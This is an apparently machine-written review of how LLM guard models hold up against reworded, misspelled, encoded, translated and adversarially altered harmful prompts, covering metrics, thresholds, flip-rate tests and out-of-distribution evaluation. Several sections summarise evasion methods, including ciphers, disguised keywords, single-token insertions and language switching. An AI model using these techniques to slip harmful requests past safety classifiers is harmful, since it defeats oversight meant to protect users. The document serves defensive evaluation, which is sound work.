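# How well guard models handle reworded and new harmful prompts, and whether asking more screening questions helps

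## What guard models do and how their errors are counted

A guard model is a separate classifier that labels the text going into or coming out of a large language model as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use guards because a model's own training to refuse harmful requests sometimes fails, and because they can add or retune a guard without changing the model behind it. Most guards are themselves language models, often fairly small ones. This makes them good at classifying ordinary requests, but it also means that a change of wording, an unusual group of users or a new trick can change the label.

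### Where a guard sits

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's safety training. It sorts guards by when they act. A guard in front of the model checks the prompt. If it blocks the prompt, the model never receives it, which also saves the computation needed to answer. A guard behind the model checks the response before the user sees it, and some guards work while the model is still generating. When a guard blocks, the user usually gets a stock refusal instead of the answer.

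A single guard model can screen both prompts and responses. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats these as separate tasks, because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly supply it, but switches between them by changing only the wording of the model's instruction. A guard's performance on prompts is a poor guide to its performance on responses. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on prompts, final responses and the intermediate reasoning that some models write before they answer. Fourteen did best on prompts and worst on the reasoning.

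A jailbreak has to get past both the guard and the model before anyone receives harmful text. The model will refuse some of the prompts that a guard misses, so a guard's miss rate on prompts is not the rate at which harm reaches users.

### From text to verdict

Most open guards reach a verdict by putting a question to a language model. The developer writes a fixed instruction that holds the text to check, a policy (a definition of hate speech, say) and a request to answer Yes or No. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one, and the guard compares the probabilities of the two answer tokens:

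score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Suppose the model gives Yes a probability of 0.30 and No 0.60, and spreads the remaining 0.10 over other tokens. The score is 0.30/0.90, or about 0.33. The guard blocks any text that scores above a set threshold, so it would pass this text at a threshold of 0.5 and block it at 0.3.

Developers vary this method slightly. The formula in *ShieldGemma* (2024) has two extra settings that pull scores towards 0.5, but both were switched off in its published tests. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) adds up the probabilities of spelling variants such as "yes" and "Yes" among the 20 most probable tokens. Llama Guard's answer tokens are "safe" and "unsafe". Other designs ask the model a list of yes-or-no screening questions and combine the answers.

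A guard that uses whichever answer the model writes also has a threshold, even though nobody chose it. If the model always writes the more probable of the two tokens, the threshold is 0.5.

A score of 0.33 means a 33% chance of harm only if the guard is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is correct. Good guards can be badly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard ranks harmful text above harmless text very well but still makes many of its mistakes with a confidence above 90%.

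### The main open guards

Five families of guard, all with openly available weights, recur in the research.

- Llama Guard, from Meta, began in 2023 with a model of 7 billion parameters, and the newest version among the 18 guards that Wu and colleagues tested in 2026 is Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion.
- ShieldGemma, from Google, comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and checks one policy per question; its successor in name, which *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes, moderates images, so the 2024 models remain the text version.
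- Granite Guardian, from IBM, looks for harmful content and also for answers that the supplied documents do not support; version 4.1 is the current one, which IBM calls a direct replacement for version 3.3.
- WildGuard, which *WildGuard* (2024) introduced, is a single model that detects harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.
- Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), covers 119 languages and dialects, adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, and includes a variant that checks a response token by token as it appears.

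Published scores often belong to older versions than the ones on offer. The Granite Guardian figures below, for instance, are for version 3.0.

### Reworded requests, unfamiliar data and new attacks

A guard model that did well at release can do badly later for three different reasons, and people often call all three a lack of "robustness".

The same request can arrive in other words. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so the correct verdict stays the same, and a tester who trusts the paraphrases needs no new labels to find errors: if the verdict changes, the guard was wrong at least once. (The share of texts for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict is the label flip rate.)

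The mix of data can also differ from the one the developers used, even when nobody is attacking the guard. This is called distribution shift. ToxicChat, a common test set, consists of queries that real users typed into a chatbot demo in spring 2023, while SimpleSafetyTests is a set of 100 harmful prompts that researchers wrote by hand. Two such sets differ in topics, style and the share of harmful prompts. They often differ in their definition of harm as well, because each set's labellers followed their own policy. Researchers call the resulting fall in a guard's score the generalization gap. Some of this gap may come from differences between policies rather than from the guard misinterpreting the text.

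Guards also face attack families that did not exist when they were built. An attack family is a group of harmful prompts that share one way of hiding or framing the request. Early filters flagged prompts whose text was statistically improbable, and Wang and colleagues note that this works only against attacks that attach unreadable strings to a request. Such filters miss requests disguised in fluent prose. A test set cannot include attacks invented after it was made, so a high score on old attacks is weak evidence that a guard will catch new ones.

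A guard model that fails on reworded prompts needs to become more consistent across wordings. If it fails on unfamiliar data, the operator needs labelled samples of their own traffic, and if it fails on new attacks, someone needs to keep collecting them. An operator can't tell which of these problems to work on from a lower score on a second benchmark alone.

### Counting the errors

A guard can miss a harmful input or block a harmless one. Recall, which some papers call the true positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the guard blocks. Other papers report the false negative rate, the share of harmful inputs that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from only one class of input, so neither changes when harmful prompts become rarer, as long as the mix of prompts within each class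 stays the same.

Precision mixes the classes. It is the share of blocked inputs that really are harmful. The F1 score, the figure that guard papers quote most readily, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

All of these figures are measured at a single threshold. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall.

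F1 and AUPRC both depend on how much of the test set is harmful, so comparing them across datasets can mislead. Inan and colleagues report that Llama Guard's AUPRC for prompts was 0.945 on Meta's own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat. Distribution shift surely explains some of that gap, but Llama Guard would have scored lower on ToxicChat even if it had ranked the prompts equally well, because a smaller share of them are harmful. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the harmful share, which was about 48% in Meta's data and 13% in the part of the ToxicChat test set that Padhi and colleagues used.

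F1 can be similarly misleading when most prompts in a test set are harmful. SimpleSafetyTests contains no harmless prompts, so no guard can make a false positive on it, and a guard that blocked everything would score a perfect F1 of 1. On the prompts in *TRACE*, 57% of which are unsafe, blocking everything would score roughly 0.73. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.67 there and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma 0.60, but that doesn't make them less useful than a guard that blocks everything. Both missed many unsafe prompts, presumably in exchange for fewer false positives, which raise F1 only a little when so many of the prompts are unsafe.

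### When harmful prompts are rare

Benchmarks contain plenty of harmful prompts because researchers need them. Live traffic may contain very few. Take a guard with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, and run it first on a balanced test and then on 100,000 prompts of which 100 are harmful:

| | Balanced test | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 1,000 | 99,900 |
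| Harmful prompts blocked | 900 | 90 |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 20 | 1,998 |
| Precision | 97.8% | 4.3% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.08 |

The guard has not become worse and still catches nine in ten harmful prompts, but about 96% of the prompts it blocks in live traffic are harmless. The F1 of 0.94 did not reflect this.

*ConformalGuard* (2026) gives a milder example from email security. A team receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing, and runs a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The classifier sends about 500 legitimate emails a day to an analyst, slightly more than the 450 phishing emails it catches.

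With the same recall on the table's live traffic, the guard could block at most about one in 1,100 harmless prompts if half of its blocks are to be correct. Few benchmarks could distinguish a guard that meets this limit from one that doesn't. The Aegis prompts that Padhi and colleagues used include 126 harmless ones, so wrongly blocking just one of them gives a false positive rate of 0.8%.

### Comparing two guards

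Any guard with an adjustable threshold can raise its recall by blocking more prompts, both harmful and harmless. Comparing the recall of different guards without holding the false positive rate fixed therefore partly compares their thresholds.

Padhi and colleagues ran several guards on one pooled collection of tests. Their own 2-billion-parameter model, Granite Guardian, scored higher than the original Llama Guard on F1 (0.674 to 0.659) but lower on AUC (0.782 to 0.824). Granite Guardian caught 75% of the harmful inputs and Llama Guard 53%, but their precision (61% and 86%) implies that Granite Guardian also produced more than five times as many false positives. Its F1 was higher because it used a laxer threshold, even though it separated harmful from harmless inputs less well overall.

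The same model can score very differently depending on how it is set up. In that comparison the largest ShieldGemma had an F1 of 0.177 on ToxicChat, while *ShieldGemma* reports 0.729. Google's team took the highest score across six harm policies and reported F1 at the best threshold for the dataset, whereas the IBM team asked about a single policy and accepted whichever answer the model wrote. The two teams also used different selections of the data, so the threshold cannot account for the whole gap. Even so, the low-scoring run had an AUC of 0.880, which means the model ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones fairly well but the cut-off separated them poorly.

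Choosing the threshold after seeing the test results noticeably inflates a guard's score. Qwen3Guard can run in a strict mode, which counts "controversial" text as unsafe, or a loose mode, which counts it as safe, and these modes act much like two thresholds. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the largest model an average F1 of 90.0 out of 100 on English prompts, but discloses that this figure uses the better mode for each benchmark. An operator has to pick a mode without knowing which will score better. With either mode alone, the report's figures average about 86, which is below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard.

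To compare guards fairly, the tester chooses a false positive rate, such as 1%, sets each guard's threshold so that it blocks that share of the same harmless prompts, and then compares recall on the same harmful ones. AUC can't replace this comparison because it averages performance over all false positive rates, including those no operator would tolerate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard for text and images that reasons before it answers and gives 99.8% of inputs a score of practically 0 or 1. That leaves almost no room to adjust the threshold, and at a 1% false positive rate the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

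The harmless prompts used to set the threshold also have to resemble the ones users actually send. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a simpler kind of filter, which measures how similar an AI agent's replies are to other texts. A threshold that produced no false positives on 192 calibration replies flagged 15 of 192 new harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from another. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) guards against this by setting thresholds on real users' prompts as well as on a curated set, then reporting the false positive rate on prompts held back from calibration.

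Some guards return only a verdict and no score, and Google criticized WildGuard for this. Such a guard has a single false positive rate, which testers can't adjust to meet a chosen limit. To compare it with a guard that returns scores, they can measure that rate, adjust the second guard's threshold until its rate matches, and then compare recall.

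## Testing whether rewording changes the verdict

A paraphrase test can expose a guard's errors without new labels, but it can't show that a verdict was right. A guard that blocks everything, for example, passes because its verdict never changes. Testers therefore also need an ordinary accuracy test with labels.

### Running the test

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, set out a procedure that works with any guard that returns a score:

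1. Ask a language model for several rewordings of each text that keep its meaning and tone.
2. Ask a language model to judge each rewording against the original, and discard those that change the meaning.
3. Run the original and the surviving paraphrases through the guard.
4. Count the original as flipped if at least one paraphrase lands on the other side of the threshold.
5. Report flips separately for originals with a confident score and originals with a score near the threshold.

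The last step separates small score shifts from serious failures. A score that moves from 0.48 to 0.52 changes the verdict, but the guard had low confidence both times. If the score moves from 0.05 to 0.60, rewording alone has overturned a confident verdict.

The filter in step 2 needs checking too, because a flipped verdict may be correct if the paraphrase changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos used one small model, Qwen 1.5 with 4 billion parameters, to write and judge the paraphrases. They tested the judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted as equivalent had a human rating of at least 4 out of 5. This rose to 83% when they accepted only answers to which the judge gave a probability of at least 95%, but the judge then found just 14.5% of the equivalent pairs. The filter was probably right more than 64% of the time when it accepted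 a paraphrase in actual use, because only about a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent, whereas most sentences written as paraphrases presumably are.

Even so, some doubtful pairs got through. In one published example, "Don't let anyone in" was paraphrased as "Prevent any unauthorized access". The larger Llama Guard 3 gave the first a safety score of 0.21 and the second 0.90. But the second sentence lets authorized people in, so it is a different instruction, and the difference in scores may be justified. Reading a sample of the flipped pairs would catch cases like this.

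The label flip rate also depends on how many paraphrases the tester writes. If each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of changing the verdict, the label flip rate is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, with 10 paraphrases per text, and about 64% with 20. Two published rates are therefore comparable only if the testers used similar numbers of paraphrases, and it helps to also report the share of individual paraphrases that change the verdict.

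### Flip rates for six guards

Pinneri and Louizos tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma on statements from ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset for detecting implicit hate speech. Their scores are reversed from those earlier in this report, so 1 means certainly safe and 0 means certainly unsafe, with the threshold at 0.5. The table gives the label flip rates in percent.

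| Guard | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Unsure (0.25 to 0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.8 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.6 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.5 |

The high rates in the middle column are unsurprising. The first column is more worrying, because between 36% and 75% of the texts that a guard had confidently marked unsafe had at least one rewording that it marked safe. Fewer than 1% of texts flipped the other way, from confidently safe to unsafe.

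I would not rely on the exact figures in the first column, which probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some of the percentages seem to come from small samples (35.71% is 5 in 14, for instance), so a few texts may change them a lot. The paraphrasing model may also have toned down hateful texts. In one published example, a demand to exclude disabled people from society became a recommendation to separate them for their own protection, and the safety score rose from 0.26 to 0.87. The guard should still have blocked the paraphrase, which is objectionable but milder than the original.

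A cleaner test in the same paper used refusals that people had written and checked by hand, since a refusal is harmless however the assistant phrases it. The larger Llama Guard 3 gave every phrasing an average safety score of at least 0.96 across the preceding prompts, but for some prompts, swapping one refusal for another changed the score by as much as 0.99. Such cases barely show in an average over many prompts.

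Pinneri and Louizos reworded only model responses, so an operator who screens user prompts can't assume these rates apply. A guard's stability, like its accuracy, can differ between prompts and responses. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents to the guard's input without changing the prompt or response, as happens in systems that look up sources before answering. On average, this flipped 10.9% of verdicts on prompts and 8.4% of verdicts on responses. GPT-oss-20B was the second most robust guard on prompts but the least robust on responses.

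### Training a guard to score paraphrases alike

Pinneri and Louizos also used the paraphrase sets to retrain the guards. The training needs no human labels. For each set of paraphrases it computes one target score from the guard's own scores, then adjusts the guard to bring every paraphrase closer to that target. The quantity to minimize is the average distance from the target, known as an L1 loss:

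loss = (|p₁ − target| + … + |pₙ − target|) / n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the scores of the n paraphrases. The training changes only a small set of weights added to the original model, so it ran on a single graphics card.

The difficulty is choosing the target score. Suppose five paraphrases have safety scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.95. The first three are confidently unsafe, but the mean is 0.37, so training towards it makes the guard less sure about those three. The median is 0.15, which is still confidently unsafe. In practice, both targets made the guards more lenient, and the larger guards no longer scored any texts as confidently unsafe. Verdicts flipped less often, but mostly because the guards now called nearly everything safe. Accuracy also fell slightly on BeaverTails, a test set of responses with human safety labels.

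The pull of outliers explains the drift for the mean but not for the median, which doesn't depend on how far away the outliers are. I suspect the training data were lopsided. If most paraphrase sets already score as safe, and the same few weights apply to all of them, raising every score is an easy way to reduce the total loss.

The authors' own target depends on the skew of the scores. The method works as follows:

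- It converts each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1.
- It measures skew from the quartiles, as (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2 × median) / (Q₃ − Q₁).
- If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, it sets the target low, for example at the 25th percentile. In the example above that is 0.10.
- If a few score much less safe than the rest, it sets the target high, for example at the 75th percentile.
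- If the scores are roughly symmetric, it sets the target slightly below the middle, for example at the 40th percentile.

This rule follows the majority of the scores, so Pinneri and Louizos are only half right to call it conservative. If a guard recognizes a harmful text in one wording and misses it in four, the scores have a tail on the unsafe side, and the rule trains the guard to miss the wording it had recognized. No method that learns only from the guard's own scores can correct a mistake that the guard makes on the whole set.

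Still, accuracy on BeaverTails rose for five of the six guards with this target, and by 1.6 percentage points on average across all six, which is decent evidence that the guards did more than become uniformly lenient. The next table gives the results before and after training, in percent. The middle columns split the flips at the threshold itself by whether the guard judged the original unsafe or safe.

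| Guard | Flip rate, average of the three bins | Flip rate, original unsafe | Flip rate, original safe | BeaverTails accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5 → 24.7 | 59.1 → 50.0 | 0.5 → 1.6 | 72.5 → 74.5 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9 → 18.2 | 79.5 → 36.8 | 1.3 → 2.9 | 68.7 → 72.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 27.9 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 65.4 | 1.5 → 2.3 | 80.8 → 82.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 28.4 → 15.2 | 67.4 → 46.8 | 4.3 → 3.6 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
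| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8 → 15.7 | 59.4 → 35.7 | 1.1 → 1.8 | 47.7 → 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0 → 6.5 | 63.6 → 33.8 | 0.8 → 3.6 | 48.0 → 49.1 |

The paper's headline reduction of about 58% matches the average relative fall in the first column of results. That column is a poor measure because it weights the three bins equally, however many texts each one holds, and training moves texts between bins.

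The paper's own results illustrate the problem. Temperature scaling, a standard way to make a model less overconfident, divides the log-odds of every score by a constant. This pulls scores towards 0.5 without moving any of them across it, so every verdict and every flip stays the same. Yet temperature scaling cut the larger ShieldGemma's average flip rate from 29.8% to 1.1%, because texts changed bins.

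Splitting at the threshold avoids this and gives a more modest result. Flips from unsafe to safe fell by about a third on average, but flips from safe to unsafe became more common in five of the six guards. The rates of safe-to-unsafe flips are small, but they may apply to far more texts. If 95% of the texts had a safe verdict both before and after training, the larger Llama Guard's overall flip rate would have risen from about 3.5% to 4.0%.

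ShieldGemma's accuracy stayed below 50% throughout, so at this threshold its verdicts became more consistent but were still not very useful. Calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, shrank for the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models but grew for both Granite Guardian models.

To compare a guard before and after such training, a tester should sort the originals into bins by the guard's scores from before training and use the same bins for both versions. The tester should also count the verdicts that flip at the threshold the operator uses.

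### Styles that were missing from training

Pinneri and Louizos tested whether a guard model trained to judge paraphrases consistently would also do so in styles left out of its training. They rewrote responses as Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk, and they conclude that the gains in consistency generalize.

For confidently unsafe texts the results support them. The flip rate fell in all six guards, in the smaller Llama Guard from 85% to 27%. For unsure texts it fell in five of six, though it remained between 56% and 82% in those five. For confidently safe texts, the training helped three guards and harmed three:

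| Guard | Confidently safe texts that flip, before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 13.3 | 17.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 18.9 | 26.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 49.4 | 30.3 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 9.7 | 4.0 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 11.5 | 10.2 |

Four of the 18 bins got worse, including the larger Granite Guardian's unsure texts, which went from 69% to 72%. So the claim holds for texts the guard already blocks, but is doubtful for texts it lets through.

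Before training, the verdict flipped for fewer than 1% of confidently safe texts when they were reworded as ordinary paraphrases, and for between 6% and 49% when they were rewritten in the unfamiliar styles. Unusual English alone seems to push some guards towards an unsafe verdict, Granite Guardian most of all. The rewrites were machine-made, and Pinneri and Louizos call for tests with variants written by people. They also warn that the paraphrases used in training may share quirks of style with those in the test.

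### Harmless prompts that get blocked

If the original text was harmless, a flip to unsafe means that the guard turns away a legitimate user because of their phrasing. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi measured how often five guards block paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of requests that sound dangerous but aren't. At their default thresholds, Granite Guardian, WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service blocked between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases.

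Those prompts are designed to trigger false alarms, so the false positive rates should be much lower on everyday traffic. These rates also don't measure how often rewording a prompt changes the verdict.

Punjabi then tried to control these errors with a permutation test, which compares a prompt's score with the scores of its own paraphrases. Suppose a tester writes nine paraphrases of a harmless prompt. If the original is interchangeable with them, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. A rule that blocks the prompt only when it ranks highest then has a false positive rate of 10%, whichever guard produced the scores.

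The ranks in the audit were clearly uneven for all five detectors, although the method assumes they are evenly spread. Tied scores could account for some of this. The new thresholds lowered the false positive rate on harmless content to between 11% and 23%. But the share of harmful prompts caught in JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, dropped from 36–100% to 10–42%, and four of the five detectors caught only 10–14%. Those four blocked harmful prompts about as rarely as harmless ones, so a block was very little evidence that a prompt was harmful.

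This is roughly what one should expect. Paraphrases of a harmful prompt are also harmful, so comparing the prompt with them cancels out much of the signal the guard is supposed to detect. The audit is useful for measuring false alarms, but I wouldn't adopt its thresholds as a fix.

### Misspellings, veiled terms and deliberate rewrites

People trying to get past a filter also alter text in ways that ordinary paraphrasing would not. In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 models: 13 dedicated guards and two versions of a general model with a moderation prompt. They altered the 100 harmful prompts of SimpleSafetyTests with misspellings, disguised keywords, ciphers and veiled expressions such as euphemisms, and altered 100 harmless prompts as a control.

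The larger Llama Guard 3 accounted for over half of all guard model downloads from Hugging Face when the testers checked in February 2025. It missed 1 of the 100 harmful prompts in SimpleSafetyTests in their original form. Applying any single kind of misspelling to the keywords raised that to between 6 and 13. When the testers picked the most effective of five kinds of misspelling for each prompt, the model missed 20, and when they picked the most effective way to disguise the keywords of each prompt, it missed 30. These figures are rough because there were only 100 prompts (20 misses are compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 29%), but the rise from 1 is far too large to be chance. The prompts are also blatant requests, and the model would probably miss subtler ones more often.

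Granite Guardian's four versions missed at most 5 of the 100 misspelled harmful prompts, even with the most effective misspelling for each. They missed so few because they often blocked prompts containing misspellings or disguised keywords, including the harmless control prompts. For disguised keywords, Bassani and Sanchez conclude that the models had learned to treat the disguise itself as unsafe. This fits the results for unfamiliar styles, where verdicts on harmless texts flipped most often in Granite Guardian. A test on harmful prompts alone would have ranked these models as the most robust. In live traffic, where nearly all prompts are harmless and many contain typing errors, they could wrongly block a great many prompts.

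Ciphers reliably got past all 15 models. General-purpose chat models can often read such text, so a guard may let through a request that the chat model behind it understands. The researchers wrote the veiled expressions by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning of the prompt. A paraphrase test generated entirely by machine could have the same problem.

Bassani and Sanchez also tried attacks that add material to a prompt. Adding a single token, chosen for its effect on the guard model, caused a wrong verdict 44.5% of the time on average. New attack families like these need different tests from rewording.

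An attacker can also search through rewordings until one works. In *Gamma-Guard*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran seven word-substitution methods and three sentence-rewriting methods against Llama Guard 2 and 3 on three datasets, with 100 examples per attack and dataset. The guards' accuracy never exceeded 35% under word substitution or 6% under sentence rewriting, and was often zero. They scored 100% on the unaltered examples, presumably because the researchers picked examples that the guards already classified correctly. Pinneri and Louizos measured only 72% accuracy for the larger Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails, one of the three datasets.

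Results like these describe the worst wording that a search can find, so an operator who expects determined attackers should plan for those flip rates. An operator whose users have no reason to evade the guard should care mainly about the flip rates from ordinary paraphrases.

Lv and colleagues added small trainable components to the guards and trained them on 300 original and 300 altered examples. Accuracy against the word and sentence attacks rose to between 66% and 100%, though the training examples covered the same broad kinds of attack as the test. Accuracy on unaltered text fell from 100% to 92–94%. The improvement on those kinds of attack is impressive, but losing 6 to 8 points on ordinary text is a serious drawback for most operators. If most of the new errors were blocks of harmless prompts, the loss would rule out using the repair.

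### Other languages

Translation is a kind of paraphrase, so a guard should give the same verdict in Swahili as in English. The most detailed recent study of language effects, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tested chat models' own refusals, which it calls "guardrails", and did not test separate guard models. The researchers sent 315 harmful prompts in each of 10 languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million responses.

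Earlier work had led researchers to expect the most failures in languages with little training data. That was true of many GPT models, which often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 from the Grok family and all 4 from DeepSeek. Across the Grok configurations, harmful prompts succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. (A configuration is one model at one setting for how random its output is, so the 22 represent far fewer distinct models.)

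Grok failed to understand the question too rarely to explain the gap in its Bengali refusals. The researchers found incomprehension in only 2.2% of cases.

They then fitted a statistical model, borrowed from educational testing, that separates four things: how safe a chat model is overall, how hard a prompt is in English, how much harder the language makes every prompt, and how much harder that particular prompt becomes in that particular language. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the last of these, though a few badly mistranslated prompts did stand out, and these are errors in the test set. The same approach would suit guard models well, because a drop in recall alone could come from either the guard's weakness in a language or poor translations.

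There is less evidence for dedicated guards. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *DecipherGuard* that harmful prompts easily got past Llama Guard when translated into a less widely supported language. They attribute this to the guard's training on English prompts. Changing register within one language can have a similar effect. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) lists prompts rewritten in classical Chinese among the threats that got past a guard in commercial use. Operators who serve several languages should measure recall and the false positive rate in each, and have native speakers check the translated prompts. The results for chat models are a good reason not to assume that English is the safe baseline.

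### Decoding the text before the guard sees it

Some changes to a text are mechanical and therefore reversible. If a program can restore the original text, the guard model doesn't have to classify the altered version.

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a very small and fast guard. A preprocessing step first decodes any text in one common encoding and marks it as decoded. The guard then converts the prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple classifier uses those numbers to estimate the probability of harm. Out of 100 encoded harmful prompts, the guard flagged 7 without the decoding step and all 100 with it. The average estimated probability of harm rose from 0.09 to 0.63, and the threshold for flagging a prompt was 0.25.

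The size of that effect leaves little doubt that decoding works when the program recognizes the encoding. But the test covered only one encoding and only harmful encoded prompts, so it didn't test whether the guard would also block harmless encoded text, which developers send to chatbots for ordinary reasons. The published rule for spotting encoded text looks for any four characters in a row from the encoding's alphabet. An ordinary four-letter word would satisfy that, so the working version must be stricter than the published rule.

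At the default threshold, the classifier tested by Ahmed and colleagues caught none of the 60 prompts from an attack that frames harmful requests as legitimate work. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60. They report that this created no false positives, because none of 2,000 harmless prompts scored above 0.027. But the same classifier had a precision of 95.2% at a threshold of 0.25, so some harmless prompts must have scored above 0.25. Unless the two figures come from different harmless prompts, they can't both be right. I would trust the lower threshold only after testing it on new traffic.

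Yang and colleagues combined decoding with further training. Their system puts machine translation and decoders for an encoding and a cipher in front of Llama Guard. They tested ten attack methods, some that disguise the text and others that wrap it in a misleading frame. Llama Guard alone blocked 57.7% of the attack prompts. Adding the decoders raised this by 18.6 points, to about 76%. Fine-tuning the guard on jailbreaks without the decoders raised it to 91.7%, and using both raised it to 92.1%.

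On that average, the decoders added almost nothing once the guard had been fine-tuned. They may still be the better first step for an operator who can't retrain a guard, since they need no training data and don't change how the guard handles plain text unless they mistake it for encoded text. Neither decoder helps with an ordinary paraphrase, which has no encoding to undo. Ahmed and colleagues say they have not yet tested paraphrased or translated attacks.

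## Testing on data and attack types the guard has not seen

To measure how a guard handles requests unlike those it was built on, a tester has to hold some prompts out of training and test the guard on those alone. Paraphrase tests don't measure this. The held-out prompts can be new ones written privately, one whole dataset, or one attack family. Each choice produces a different generalization gap, and a guard can have a large gap on one and almost none on another.

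### How a random split hides the problem

Researchers usually pool all the prompts, shuffle them, train the guard on 80% and test it on the other 20%. The guard has not seen the exact test prompts, but it has often been trained on very similar ones.

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) describes a corpus in which 16 chat models answer the same harmful questions, so each question appears at least 16 times. After a random 80/20 split, almost every question in the test set would also appear in the training set, because the chance that the 15 other rows with the same question all land in the test set is 0.2¹⁵. A classifier could therefore score well by remembering which questions tend to draw harmful answers, without learning to recognize a harmful answer. To prevent this, the study keeps all rows with the same question on the same side of the split. *DriftNet* (2026), which detects attacks on AI agents,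 separates task templates for the same reason.

Grouping deals with repeated questions, but prompts from the same dataset usually also share a source, length, layout and labelling policy. If one dataset consists entirely of harmless office emails, a classifier can learn that office emails are harmless, which will raise its score on a random split.

### Leaving out one dataset

Withholding a whole dataset from training removes that advantage. With K datasets, the tester trains K classifiers, each on all the datasets except one, and tests each classifier on the one left out of its training.

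In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested classifiers on datasets left out of their training. He used about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which he merged. About 47% of the prompts were malicious, and they included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the data that a model reads. His classifiers were probes, simple models that read a language model's internal activations instead of its written answer. On the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe had an AUC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation (repeated random splits) and 0.912 when he left out one dataset at a time. This means it rated a harmless prompt as more likely to be malicious than a truly malicious one in about 1 in 250 comparisons under the first method and about 1 in 11 under the second.

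The gap also appeared with three other language models. It was 8.0 points of AUC for the largest, Gemma 3 27B, and 16.5 for the smallest, Qwen 3.5 2B.

Official test sets don't solve the problem, because they come from the same source as the training data. Six of Fomin's datasets had one:

| Dataset | Accuracy on its official test set (%) | Accuracy with the whole dataset left out (%) |
|---|---|---|
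| Mosscap | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Enron | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9 | 96.7 |
| Deepset | 80.2 | 77.7 |

(The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little.)

The most important row for an operator is Enron, a collection of ordinary business emails. All of them are harmless, so accuracy is the share that the probe let through. The false positive rate was 0.8% on the official test set and 17.4% when Enron was left out of the probe's training data. The rate probably rose because most of the emails left in the training data contained attacks.

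As that example also shows, withholding a dataset changes the mix of the training data. The deployed guard will be trained on all the datasets, so the method tests a slightly worse guard than the real one. Pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes may also lower the AUC a little, since a score of 0.4 may not mean the same thing in each. Fomin found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

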